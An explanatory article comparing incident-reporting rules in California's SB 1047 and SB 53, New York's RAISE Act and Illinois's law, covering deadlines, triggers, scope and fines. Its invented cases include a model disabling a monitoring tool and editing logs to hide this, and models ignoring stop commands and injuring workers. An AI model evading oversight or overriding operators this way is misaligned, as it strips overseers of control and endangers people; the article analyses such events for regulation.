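# Incident-Reporting Deadlines and Scope in US Frontier AI Bills

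## What is an incident-reporting duty, and which bills contain one?

An incident-reporting duty is a legal obligation to notify a public authority of defined events within a set time. Such duties are common in fields where failures can kill people. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board takes reports of aircraft incidents, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration takes reports of vehicle defects, and two federal health agencies jointly collect reports of illness after vaccination. Since 2024, legislators in California and New York have tried to extend such duties to companies that build the most capable AI models.

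An incident-reporting duty requires a developer to tell the state when something goes seriously wrong with one of its models. Three bills are the main examples. California's SB 1047 passed the legislature in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. California's SB 53 is in force. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on January 1, 2027. The bills differ most visibly in their deadlines, which are 72 hours in SB 1047 and the RAISE Act and 15 days in SB 53. Both enacted laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours when life is in danger.

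### Why a state would want the reports

Developers know far more about their models than officials do. They have their own test results and logs of customer use, and they can see what a model does inside the company before anyone outside has heard of it. If a model gets around its developer's monitoring while doing internal work, the evidence is on the company's servers, and the state will probably never learn of it unless someone at the company reports it. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) made this argument in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Newsom commissioned in the same month that he vetoed SB 1047. They concluded that a reporting system "reduces information asymmetries between government and industry".

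Testing before release can miss failures, because testers look for the ones they can think of. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point to behaviour that emerges only in use, deliberate attacks, and uses that nobody planned for. Reports of real incidents are one of the few ways to find out about these.

Some companies share such information voluntarily, but California's legislature decided that this was not enough. In the findings that open SB 53, which the online policy archive AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lawmakers said that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily but not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

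The same findings give two uses for a report. It can alert officials to "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety" promptly enough for them to respond, and it can serve as a record that lets the state follow what AI does once deployed. A two-week delay leaves an alert with little value but may improve a record, since the developer will have had time to work out what happened. These two uses help explain much of the disagreement over deadlines. New York's legislature copied California's finding on timely reports almost word for word into New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that set the RAISE Act's final text. But California wanted the government to "monitor, assess, and respond", and New York kept only "monitor", which is odd because New York's law has the shorter deadline.

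The record also matters to legislators as evidence for later laws. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which writing rules early may lock in bad policy but waiting may leave people exposed. It presents SB 53 as partly a way to produce the evidence that later laws will need.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) credits systematic incident monitoring with safety improvements in aviation, nuclear power, drug safety and healthcare. The analogy to AI is loose, however. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries also collect near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but didn't. Collecting many of these small warnings can reveal patterns. The enacted AI laws mostly require reports of rare and grave events, so they should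 be more useful for flagging individual serious incidents than for producing statistics.

Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that running the federal government's mandatory reporting of cyber incidents would cost billions of dollars over ten years, though they think the benefits likely far exceed that. They also warn that people often fail to report even when the law requires it, as with adverse reactions to vaccines. Cost is less of a concern for frontier AI, where few companies build the models and few events qualify. Underreporting is still a serious concern, because a state that expects only a handful of reports a year would lose a large share of its information if one were missing.

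### The six parts of a reporting duty

Bommasani and colleagues list four things that the designers of a reporting system must specify: which events are covered, what information to include, who must or may report, and who receives the information. Their list omits the deadline and groups the agency that receives a report with everyone who may see it later. To compare the AI bills, it helps to add the deadline and separate the agency from the later readers, which makes six parts.

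1. Who must report. In most fields the duty falls on businesses, while members of the public may report but need not. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both follow this pattern. There is a good reason to let outsiders in, since companies have blind spots of their own: Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which humans, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.
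2. Which events count. A law can wait for actual harm, or it can include events that merely make harm more likely. SB 1047 took the wider approach. The enacted laws mostly require harm, with one exception for models that deceive their developers.
3. How fast. A deadline consists of a length of time and a starting point. Seventy-two hours from a first well-founded suspicion is a much tighter rule than 72 hours from the end of an investigation.
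4. To whom. The recipient might be a prosecutor, an emergency agency or a regulator, and each has different staff and different powers.
5. With what content. SB 53 and the RAISE Act ask for the same four items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model.
6. Who may read it. A report can hold trade secrets or describe a weakness that nobody has fixed yet. Both enacted laws therefore exempt incident reports from public-records requests, while letting officials pass them to other parts of government.

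These choices depend on one another. A short deadline is easier to meet when the form is short, and a company may write more frankly if it knows the public cannot request the report. A law can be strict in one part and lenient in another, so the deadline alone is a poor guide to how much a state will learn about incidents.

### Frontier models and frontier developers

SB 53 and the final RAISE Act share their basic definitions nearly word for word. Both start from the foundation model, an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed to produce general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The model behind a chatbot fits this definition, but a program that only reads X-rays does not.

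A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The count includes the original training run and any later training by the developer, such as fine-tuning (further training on additional data) or reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good results). A developer therefore cannot stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages.

A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model, or who has begun training one and intends to use enough computing power for it to qualify. A company can therefore become a frontier developer well before it has a product to sell. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control, so a frontier developer with little revenue of its own counts as large if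 its parent's revenue exceeded that amount.

Both laws require every frontier developer to report incidents, including a start-up with almost no revenue that has paid for a very large training run. Size matters more in the rest of the two laws. For example, only large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, the document that explains how a company manages catastrophic risks.

SB 1047's duties applied to developers of a "covered model", which the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) defines chiefly by the same 10^26 operations plus a training cost above $100 million. A second, lower threshold applied to models made by fine-tuning a covered model. SB 1047 had no revenue test, but SB 53 replaced the training-cost test with one based on the developer's revenue.

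### From SB 1047 to the RAISE Act

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The legislature passed it that August, as Rachael Myrow (2024) reported in *California could be the first state to require standards for powerful AI models*. Incident reporting was a small part of the bill, which also required written safety protocols, the ability to shut a model down completely, yearly outside audits, and identity checks on customers who rent large amounts of computing power. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, write that the bill was criticized for its liability, shutdown and customer-check provisions.

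Newsom then asked the academics and policy experts Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes to lead the working group behind the California Report. The report appeared in June 2025 and included a full chapter on incident reporting. By then Wiener had a new bill, SB 53, which he shaped around the working group's recommendations. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor". The state Senate gave SB 53 final approval on September 13, 2025, by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

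Governor Newsom signed SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA), on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) presents it as the country's first frontier AI safety law and lists the incident-reporting channel among its main features. Reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which runs an online portal for developers and members of the public (Cal OES, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*).

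New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the bill. Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign the RAISE Act until December 19, and she did so on the understanding that most of it would change.

In New York, a governor who likes a bill's aim but objects to its terms can negotiate a chapter amendment with the legislature instead of vetoing the bill. She signs the bill as it stands, and the legislature later passes a second bill with the agreed changes. In her signing memo, quoted in the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, Governor Hochul mentions an agreement with the legislature on several points, including a 72-hour reporting rule and a new office to receive the reports, and ends: "On the basis of this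 agreement, I am pleased to sign this bill."

Legislators introduced the second bill, S8828, on January 6, 2026, it passed its second chamber on March 11, and Hochul signed it on March 27, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Though called an amendment, S8828 repeals and replaces the whole article that the first bill created, taking most of its definitions from SB 53. It also moves the effective date from the ninetieth day after the first bill became law to January 1, 2027.

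Older sources on the RAISE Act may therefore describe an outdated version. The June 2025 version, as DWT describes it, covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, and it set the threshold for reportable incidents at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The final version has a revenue test and uses California's definition of an incident. It kept the 72-hour deadline, which is now the clearest difference between New York's and California's reporting rules.

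The office that will receive incident reports under New York's RAISE Act is part of the state's Department of Financial Services and has opened registration for large frontier developers. On November 17, 2026, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act, as EconoTimes reported in *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law that covers incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

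The table gives the main terms of the three bills as they stood in early December 2026.

| Bill | Headline deadline | Recipient | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | 72 hours | Attorney General | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| SB 53 (California) | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | OES; for the 24-hour alert, any appropriate authority | In force since January 1, 2026 |
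| RAISE Act (New York), as amended | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | DFS office; for the 24-hour alert, any appropriate authority | Signed; takes effect on January 1, 2027 |

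## Which companies and which events do the bills cover?

Because SB 53 and the final RAISE Act generally require a report only after actual harm, they exclude some alarming events, such as the theft of a model, but cover a few small accidents that SB 1047 might well have missed.

### SB 1047: events that raise the risk of critical harm

The reportable event in SB 1047 was an AI safety incident. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defines it as an incident that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" by any of these means:

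- A model acts autonomously in a way that no user requested.
- A model's weights escape, or someone steals them, uses them maliciously, releases them by accident or gets access to them without permission. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model.
- Technical or administrative controls fail critically, including those that limit who can modify the model.
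- Someone uses the model without authorization to cause critical harm or materially enable it.

An event could be reportable even if it caused no harm. The developer had to judge whether the event was one of the listed types and whether it raised the risk of something much worse.

The item on autonomous behavior is very broad on its own, since AI agents take many small steps that nobody specifically asked for. The bill relied on the condition about risk to exclude trivial cases. But it set no minimum for the increase in risk, and "demonstrably" concerns how well a developer can show the increase, so a small but provable increase would apparently have been enough.

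Critical harm covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model carried out or gave precise instructions for. The same thresholds applied when a model acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a crime for a person, if that crime required intent, recklessness or gross negligence. Other grave harms of comparable severity also counted. The bill put no number on "mass casualties". It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm from a combination of programs to which the model had not materially contributed.

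### New York's first version

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 plainly draws on SB 1047. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) uses the term "safety incident" and lists almost the same events. It drops the requirement that unauthorized use be aimed at or lead to critical harm, and it counts any known case of critical harm as an incident. It also changes the test for linking a listed event to the risk of critical harm.

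SB 1047's wording was ambiguous. It could mean that the incident must itself be, for example, a theft of weights, or that the incident must raise the risk of critical harm through such a theft. Under the second reading, a failed break-in that exposed a security hole might count. New York's wording rules out that reading by requiring the incident to be one of the listed kinds.

New York also required "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk", where SB 1047 required an actual increase. A model that ignores its instructions doesn't become more dangerous by doing so, but its developer learns that it was more dangerous than anyone thought. SB 1047's test works well for a theft but poorly for a discovery like this. New York's test works for both, which makes it better suited to a reporting law, since such discoveries are much of what a state would want reported.

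The harm had to reach the first version's higher threshold of 100 casualties or $1 billion. It also had to result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting with no meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime for a person. The bill had no equivalent of SB 1047's separate category for cyberattacks, so giving human hackers precise instructions did not count. If a person's act came between the model and the harm, the developer also had to consider whether its activities were a substantial factor, whether it could have foreseen the act, and whether it could reasonably have prevented the harm. These are questions for a lawsuit, and a company would struggle to answer them in the first days after a disaster.

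### The definition that the states enacted

New York's chapter amendment replaced all of this with California's definition. The four categories of critical safety incident match almost word for word in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's text of the amendment. Illinois has since adopted them too, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, so any gap in the definition exists in all three states. Governor JB Pritzker signed the act in July 2026, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws together as a de facto national standard.

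Two of the four categories depend on the term "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. The harm must come from a single incident, and in that incident the model must do at least one of the following:

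- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information available in similar form from a source other than a foundation model, lawful activity by the federal government, and harm from combined software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Property can be intangible, but a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count.

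With that in place, a critical safety incident is any of these:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
2. Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, under further conditions described below.

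Because the category on weights covers only an incident that "results" in injury, thieves could copy the weights of the most capable model in the world and the developer would have nothing to report until someone was hurt. Even then, the developer would have to connect the injury, perhaps months later and in another country, to a copy it can no longer observe. This category will probably produce very few reports.

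Loss of control also counts only if it causes a physical injury. A model that escaped its developer's systems, ran for a week on rented computers and drained bank accounts would not fall into this category if nobody was hurt. The injury can be slight, however, and one person's broken finger counts as "bodily injury". The enacted texts do not define "loss of control" either.

These limits were added to SB 53 between July and September 2025. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the July draft, lists theft of model weights as reportable even without harm, and loss of control as reportable if it damaged property. In September, the committee wrote that the change addressed opposition concerns and limited some categories to events that "actually result in harm".

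Other edits between July and September drew less notice. Two of them narrowed the bill. The July draft counted harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct" as well as from a single incident, so several $300 million attacks could together have reached the $1 billion threshold. It also covered models that "assist in a cyberattack", while the final text covers only attacks that a model conducts without meaningful human oversight. A third edit broadened the bill by lowering the casualty threshold from more than 100 people to more than 50.

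SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers still uses a somewhat wider definition of a critical safety incident. It includes theft of model weights that leads only to property damage, and it applies to any foundation model. But this definition determines which employees the chapter protects, which are those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of such incidents. It does not expand what a company must report.

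### When a model deceives its developer

Deception is the only category that requires no harm. It has five conditions, and a developer must report only if all of them hold:

1. The model uses deceptive techniques.
2. It uses them against its own developer. Deceiving a customer is not enough.
3. The purpose is to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
4. This happens outside an evaluation designed to bring out such behavior.
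5. The manner of it demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The exemption for evaluations makes sense. Developers deliberately tempt their models to cheat and hide things in tests, and they would have a reason to test less if they had to report every time a model cheated or hid something. The exemption is also fairly narrow. It covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception, so deception that turns up in a test of coding skill can still be reportable.

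The condition about catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet. The July draft of SB 53 did not include it, so almost any deception aimed at a developer's monitoring would have been reportable. Under the final text, the developer must also conclude that the behavior shows a material increase in the risk of more than 50 casualties or over $1 billion in damage. The laws do not give a baseline for measuring the increase.

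Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, an article about that year's OpenAI–Hugging Face breach, object that a developer often cannot tell whether these conditions hold without investigating further. Whether a model was deceptive, for example, may depend on what it was trying to do, which is hard to establish. They argue that incident reports exist to produce this kind of information, so a law should not require a company to have it before it has to report. The objection is strong, but it also applies to SB 1047, which asked developers for a judgment about risk too. A law that requires reports before harm occurs has to rely on some such judgment or require reports of everything.

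Arnold and Llerena would make theft of weights and loss of control reportable even when no harm results, and would also count unexpected events and security failures. The argument for the enacted approach is that an injury is a definite fact, so companies can apply a harm test more consistently than a test that depends on their opinion of whether risk has increased. This argument is fair for some events but weak for the theft of weights, which is as definite a fact as an injury and usually happens earlier.

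### Must the harm itself be catastrophic?

The category for harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk" has two plausible readings, and the difference between them is large.

On the strict reading, a catastrophic risk materializes only when more than 50 people are dead or seriously injured or the damage exceeds $1 billion, because the law defines the risk by its outcome. Arnold and Llerena read the law this way and call it an exceptionally high bar for a basic report that takes little effort.

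On the loose reading, any harm counts if it comes from the kind of event the definition describes. The numerical thresholds are in the definition of the risk, which concerns what could foreseeably happen, and not in the category itself. Suppose a model attacks a power grid on its own and could foreseeably have caused $2 billion in damage, but engineers restore power quickly and the damage comes to $600 million. One could reasonably call that a catastrophic risk that materialized but did less damage than it might have.

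Some evidence outside the definition supports the loose reading. SB 53 requires a liberal construction "to effectuate its purposes", and one of those purposes is prompt warning of emerging risks. A report filed only after 51 people had died would not serve that purpose, because the state would almost certainly already know about the deaths. The Assembly committee's September analysis also gives the example of a company detecting that its model helped to develop a bioweapon, and describes this as a critical incident that calls for immediate notice to law enforcement. The committee clearly did not expect the company to wait for a fifty-first casualty. But the example goes further than the loose reading allows, because the category requires some harm and an unused weapon may not have caused any. The committee may therefore have misdescribed the text, which makes its example weaker evidence.

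The strict reading is closer to the ordinary meaning of the words, though the loose one better serves the law's purpose. A company that preferred not to report could defend the strict reading in good faith, so that reading will probably prevail in practice unless officials reject it. New York is better placed than California to reject it, because its DFS office can make rules to implement the act generally, whereas SB 53 lets OES make rules only to designate equivalent federal standards.

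### Four invented events

The following cases show how much the definitions differ. Assume that each involves a model large and expensive enough for every bill to cover it.

- Thieves copy a model's weights. As far as anyone knows, nobody has been hurt.
- A company uses its own model to write software. The model switches off a monitoring tool and edits the logs so that its supervisors won't notice.
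- A model running warehouse robots in a trial ignores repeated commands to stop, and a robot breaks a worker's arm.
- Criminals break a developer's terms of use and give its model a broad goal. The model plans and carries out an attack on a regional power grid without further human direction. The damage is $600 million, and nobody is hurt.

| Event | SB 1047 | RAISE Act, June 2025 version | SB 53 and final RAISE Act |
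|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights, nobody hurt | Reportable if the theft demonstrably raises the risk of critical harm | Reportable if the theft is evidence of a raised risk | Not reportable |
| Deception in ordinary internal use | Reportable if it demonstrably raises the risk of critical harm | Reportable if it is evidence of a raised risk | Reportable if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |
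| Loss of control, one person injured | Reportable only if it raises the risk of much greater harm | Reportable only if it is evidence of such a risk | Reportable |
| $600 million attack on the grid | Reportable | Probably reportable, as evidence that a $1 billion attack could happen | Not reportable on the strict reading; arguable on the loose one |

The theft is the clearest loss of coverage, because the enacted laws let a developer leave it unreported without having to justify the decision. Under SB 1047 or New York's first version, the developer could have avoided reporting it only by arguing that its model added nothing to what criminals could already do. That might be true of an old model if anyone can download an equivalent, but it would be hard to defend for a new one.

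The result for the deception case is almost the same under every bill. Each definition requires the behavior to point to a risk of severe harm, though the wording and thresholds differ slightly. Deception is the only area where the enacted laws kept SB 1047's general approach. In this example, the edited logs easily meet the first four conditions, so coverage depends on the last. A company could reasonably argue that a model hiding a skipped check on office software reveals little about mass casualties, or that a model that would disable its monitoring is dangerous wherever it does so. The law gives little guidance on which view is right, and the company makes the first decision.

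The enacted laws are usually less strict than SB 1047, but they are stricter for the warehouse accident. A broken arm falls far short of a critical harm, so under SB 1047 the accident would matter only as a sign of something worse, and a fault in one robot trial might not be. Under SB 53 and the final RAISE Act, the injury is enough to make the accident reportable, as long as a model that ignores stop commands counts as a loss of control. The enacted definition is therefore not simply a narrower version of SB 1047's.

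The grid attack causes $600 million in damage, which is above SB 1047's $500 million threshold but below the $1 billion threshold in the later texts. New York's first version also used $1 billion, but it would probably still have covered this attack because it applied to risk, and $600 million in damage caused by a model alone is good evidence that the model could cause $1 billion. The exact threshold matters less in a law that covers risk than in one that requires actual harm, where it decides whether the event is covered. The change from risk to harm therefore narrowed the duty more than the increase from $500 million to $1 billion did.

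The answers change if human hackers direct every step of this attack, using precise instructions from the model. SB 1047 explicitly covered that case. Under the enacted laws, a cyberattack contributes to catastrophic risk only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight, so an attack that people supervise apparently doesn't count as a catastrophic risk even if it causes $5 billion in damage.

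Or suppose the model acts alone, as in the original example, and a hospital patient dies during the blackout. One death is too few for the catastrophic-risk category on the strict reading, but it is enough if the attack counts as a loss of control. It is unclear whether the attack counts, because the model was pursuing the goal the criminals gave it, but its developer had no control over it.

Counting the damage could also be difficult. SB 1047 referred simply to "damage", while the enacted laws refer to damage to property or loss of it. Much of the cost of a blackout is lost trade, which may not qualify, so a blackout that cost the economy $1.5 billion could fall below the threshold.

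### Who must report, and who can be fined

SB 1047 would have required whoever trained a covered model to report incidents. This included companies that fine-tuned someone else's covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. Developers would also have had to report incidents involving modified copies they controlled, but not what others did with their own copies of published weights.

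New York's first version applied to "large developers", which it defined by their spending on training rather than their revenue. It also covered distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. A model distilled from a frontier model counted as a frontier model itself if the computing power to make it cost more than $5 million. The enacted laws have no such provision, so a distilled model seems to count only if its own training exceeds 10^26 operations, even though it may have inherited much of the larger model's ability.

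SB 53 and the final RAISE Act require every frontier developer to report incidents, but the RAISE Act exempts universities in New York that are doing academic research on AI and Empire AI, a research consortium. It also covers only models that are developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. SB 53 has neither the exemptions nor the geographical limit. It encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving foundation models below the frontier threshold.

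In both enacted laws, the reporting section applies to "a frontier developer", but the penalty section applies only to "a large frontier developer". A smaller frontier developer that conceals a critical safety incident breaks the law but faces no civil penalty under either act.

| Text | Who must report | Who can be fined for failing to report | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Developers of covered models | The same developers, but only if the violation causes harm or theft or poses an imminent threat to public safety | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training; 30% for later violations |
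| RAISE Act, June 2025 version | Large developers | The same developers | $10 million; $30 million for later violations |
| SB 53 | All frontier developers | Large frontier developers | $1 million per violation |
| Final RAISE Act | All frontier developers | Large frontier developers | $1 million; $3 million for later violations |

Under SB 1047, a developer whose failure to report caused no harm or imminent threat would not have faced a civil penalty, but the Attorney General could still have asked a court to order it to comply. The first version of New York's bill also allowed such orders. The two enacted laws provide only for fines, which don't apply to smaller developers, so the state has no remedy against those developers under either law. Both leave other laws in force, and a prosecutor might be able to use one of those instead.

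According to the Assembly committee's September analysis, the two tiers are meant to put heavier obligations on companies with more resources while keeping all frontier developers under basic reporting requirements. Having fewer resources is a sensible reason to spare a start-up the work of publishing a long safety framework, but not to exempt it from fines for hiding an injury, since filing a report takes very few resources.

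Few companies will fall into the gap, because few with revenue of $500 million or less can afford a training run of more than 10^26 operations, but a well-funded start-up could. The revenue test also lags behind growth. A company with revenue of $400 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 would not count as large until January 2028, so it could go through its fastest year of growth without risking a fine.

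The reporting duty still has some force for smaller developers in California, even though the state cannot fine them for failing to report an incident. Such a failure violates SB 53 whatever the company's size, and the law bars any frontier developer from retaliating against a safety employee who tells the Attorney General about a violation. The state might therefore learn of the incident from an employee.

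## How long do developers have, and when does the clock start?

New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, and California gives them 15 days. New York's deadline is five times as strict only if both periods start at the same moment, and they may not. A company usually learns of an incident in stages. A customer calls, an engineer reads the logs, a lawyer compares the facts with the statute, and a committee makes a decision. That decision can come a week or more after the call.

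### What starts a 72-hour clock

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047, 2024) required a developer to report an incident within 72 hours of learning of it or of "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that it had occurred. A developer has a reasonable belief when it knows enough to think that an incident has probably occurred, even if it hasn't confirmed this. The clock therefore starts once the developer has those facts, and a manager who has read them in the logs can't delay it by declining to call the event an incident.

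The final RAISE Act keeps the reasonable-belief trigger. The New York State Senate's text changes the other trigger from learning of the incident to "a determination that a critical safety incident has occurred". The company chooses when to make that determination, so it might argue that the word "or" lets it use either trigger and wait until 72 hours after its own determination to report.

That argument is weak because reasonable belief almost always comes before a formal determination. A company free to choose between them would never choose reasonable belief, so those words would have no effect. If the earlier event starts the clock, both triggers are useful. The reasonable belief trigger prevents a company from putting off the deadline by continuing to investigate, and a determination gives the Attorney General a date that is easy to prove, because the company's minutes will probably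 record it.

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) avoids this problem by using only the reasonable-belief trigger, and it keeps New York's 72-hour deadline, according to the Illinois General Assembly's text. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes the act as modeled in significant part on California's and New York's laws. Most of the act, including the reporting duty, takes effect on January 1, 2027, while the duties to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor start a year later, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). New York's reporting deadline also takes effect on January 1, 2027, so California's is the only one in force until then.

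Under a reasonable-belief trigger, the clock can start before a developer is certain, but the facts must still point to every element of a critical safety incident. The clock doesn't start for a developer that knows thieves have copied its weights but has no reason to think anyone was hurt. For deception, the facts must point to both the deception and a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena objected that developers often can't tell whether those conditions hold without investigating. The trigger partly answers this objection because it doesn't require proof, but a developer that doesn't know how dangerous the behavior was could still say it lacked a reasonable belief.

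False alarms should cause little trouble, because a developer can use the 72 hours to check whether an incident occurred. Each law requires the developer to report an incident, so if it finds in that time that none occurred, it has nothing to report. If it still thinks one probably occurred when the time runs out, it has to file.

The bills don't specify whose knowledge starts the clock, and an engineer may have the facts days before the general counsel does. American courts usually treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work, which favors the earlier date. The reporting clauses make no exception for weekends, so a developer that first believes on Friday evening that an incident has occurred must report it by Monday evening.

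### What "discovering" means in California

SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from "discovering the critical safety incident" to report it, according to the text on the legal research site Counsel Stack. The reporting section does not define "discovering", so the clock could start when the developer has good reason to think an incident has happened, or only once it has established that the event meets the legal definition.

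Ordinary usage favors the early reading. A person can discover an event before classifying it, as when a plant manager discovers a leak before knowing whether it violates a permit. SB 53 also lets a developer amend its report when it "discovers information about a critical safety incident after filing", which implies that developers will file before they know everything.

The stronger argument for the late reading is that SB 53 has no reasonable-belief trigger, although the same legislature wrote one out in full in a 2024 bill by the same senator. A company could contend that the legislature knew how to start the clock early and decided not to. A weaker argument is that the reporting form requires the reasons the incident qualifies, which a company can give with confidence only once it has decided that it does. New York and Illinois require the same item, yet their clocks start at reasonable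 belief.

The early reading is probably right, but SB 53 could have avoided the doubt by borrowing the definition of discovery in federal health-privacy rules. Under those rules, the clock also starts at discovery, which is the first day that anyone on a hospital's staff knows of a data breach or would have known with reasonable diligence. OES can't easily add a definition now because its power to make rules is narrow.

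### When someone is in immediate danger

California, New York and Illinois also each require a developer to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours of discovering that such an incident puts someone at imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The wording is almost identical in all three states. SB 1047 had no equivalent.

The risk must be to people and it must still exist. An attack that is about to destroy $2 billion of property doesn't qualify unless it also threatens someone physically. An accident that injured a worker doesn't qualify either if the operators have switched the machine off and nobody else is in danger.

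The alert is also required only if the event is already a critical safety incident, which makes it much less useful. Three of the four categories require harm to have happened, so in those cases the duty covers only the danger of further injuries. Only the deception category, which requires no harm, can trigger an alert before anyone is hurt. Suppose a developer learns that thieves have copied its model's weights and plan to use them to release a pathogen tomorrow. Because nobody has been hurt yet, the theft isn't a critical safety incident, and these laws don't require the developer to call the police. Any responsible company would call anyway, and other laws may require it, but this is an odd gap in a provision meant for emergencies.

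The alert goes to an authority "that is appropriate based on the nature of that incident", which may be a law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction. That might be the fire department for a gas leak or the FBI for a planned attack. It doesn't have to be OES or the DFS office. This makes sense because, unlike an office that reviews AI reports, the fire department can evacuate a building. But the office that is supposed to understand the model may not hear about the emergency until it receives the ordinary report.

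In California and New York, it is slightly unclear whether a developer that gives the 24-hour alert still owes the ordinary report, because both laws make the ordinary duty "subject to" the 24-hour duty. The more natural reading is that the 24-hour rule prevails only where the two duties conflict, and they don't conflict, since a company can alert the police and then file with the state. The phrase could also mean that the alert replaces the report, since it would otherwise seem to add nothing. But the state's record would then lack the most dangerous incidents, because the only required notice of them would have gone to a police or fire department. Illinois left out the phrase, so a developer there clearly owes both. A careful company will do both in all three states, since the second filing is short.

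In New York and Illinois, a reasonable belief can start the clock for an ordinary report, but the 24-hour clock for an emergency alert starts when the developer "discovers" the danger, the same word California uses. Courts often presume that different words in one provision mean different things, so a company could argue that the 24 hours start only when it actually knows of the danger.

### One injury under four laws

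Suppose a frontier model controls the valves at a chemical plant during a trial. It ignores the operators' commands to stop, and a gas release injures two workers. Assume the developer is subject to all four laws and the event shows a raised risk of mass casualties, which SB 1047 would have required for an incident to be reportable.

- Hour 0: The plant calls the developer to say that something has gone wrong.
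- Hour 20: The developer's engineers read the logs and see that the model received the commands and overrode them. The developer now has a reasonable belief that a loss of control caused the injuries.
- Day 6: After an internal review, the developer's safety committee formally determines that this was a reportable incident.

| Law | Ordinary report due | 24-hour alert due, if danger continues and discovery dates from hour 20 |
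|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Hour 92 | None |
| Final RAISE Act | Hour 92 | Hour 44 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Hour 92 | Hour 44 |
| SB 53 | About day 16, or day 21 if discovery means the formal determination | Hour 44 |

Hour 92 falls on the fourth day, two days before the committee decides, so the first report in New York and Illinois will describe a probable but unconfirmed incident. In California, the company could file after its committee decides, and on the late reading it would have another 15 days after the decision.

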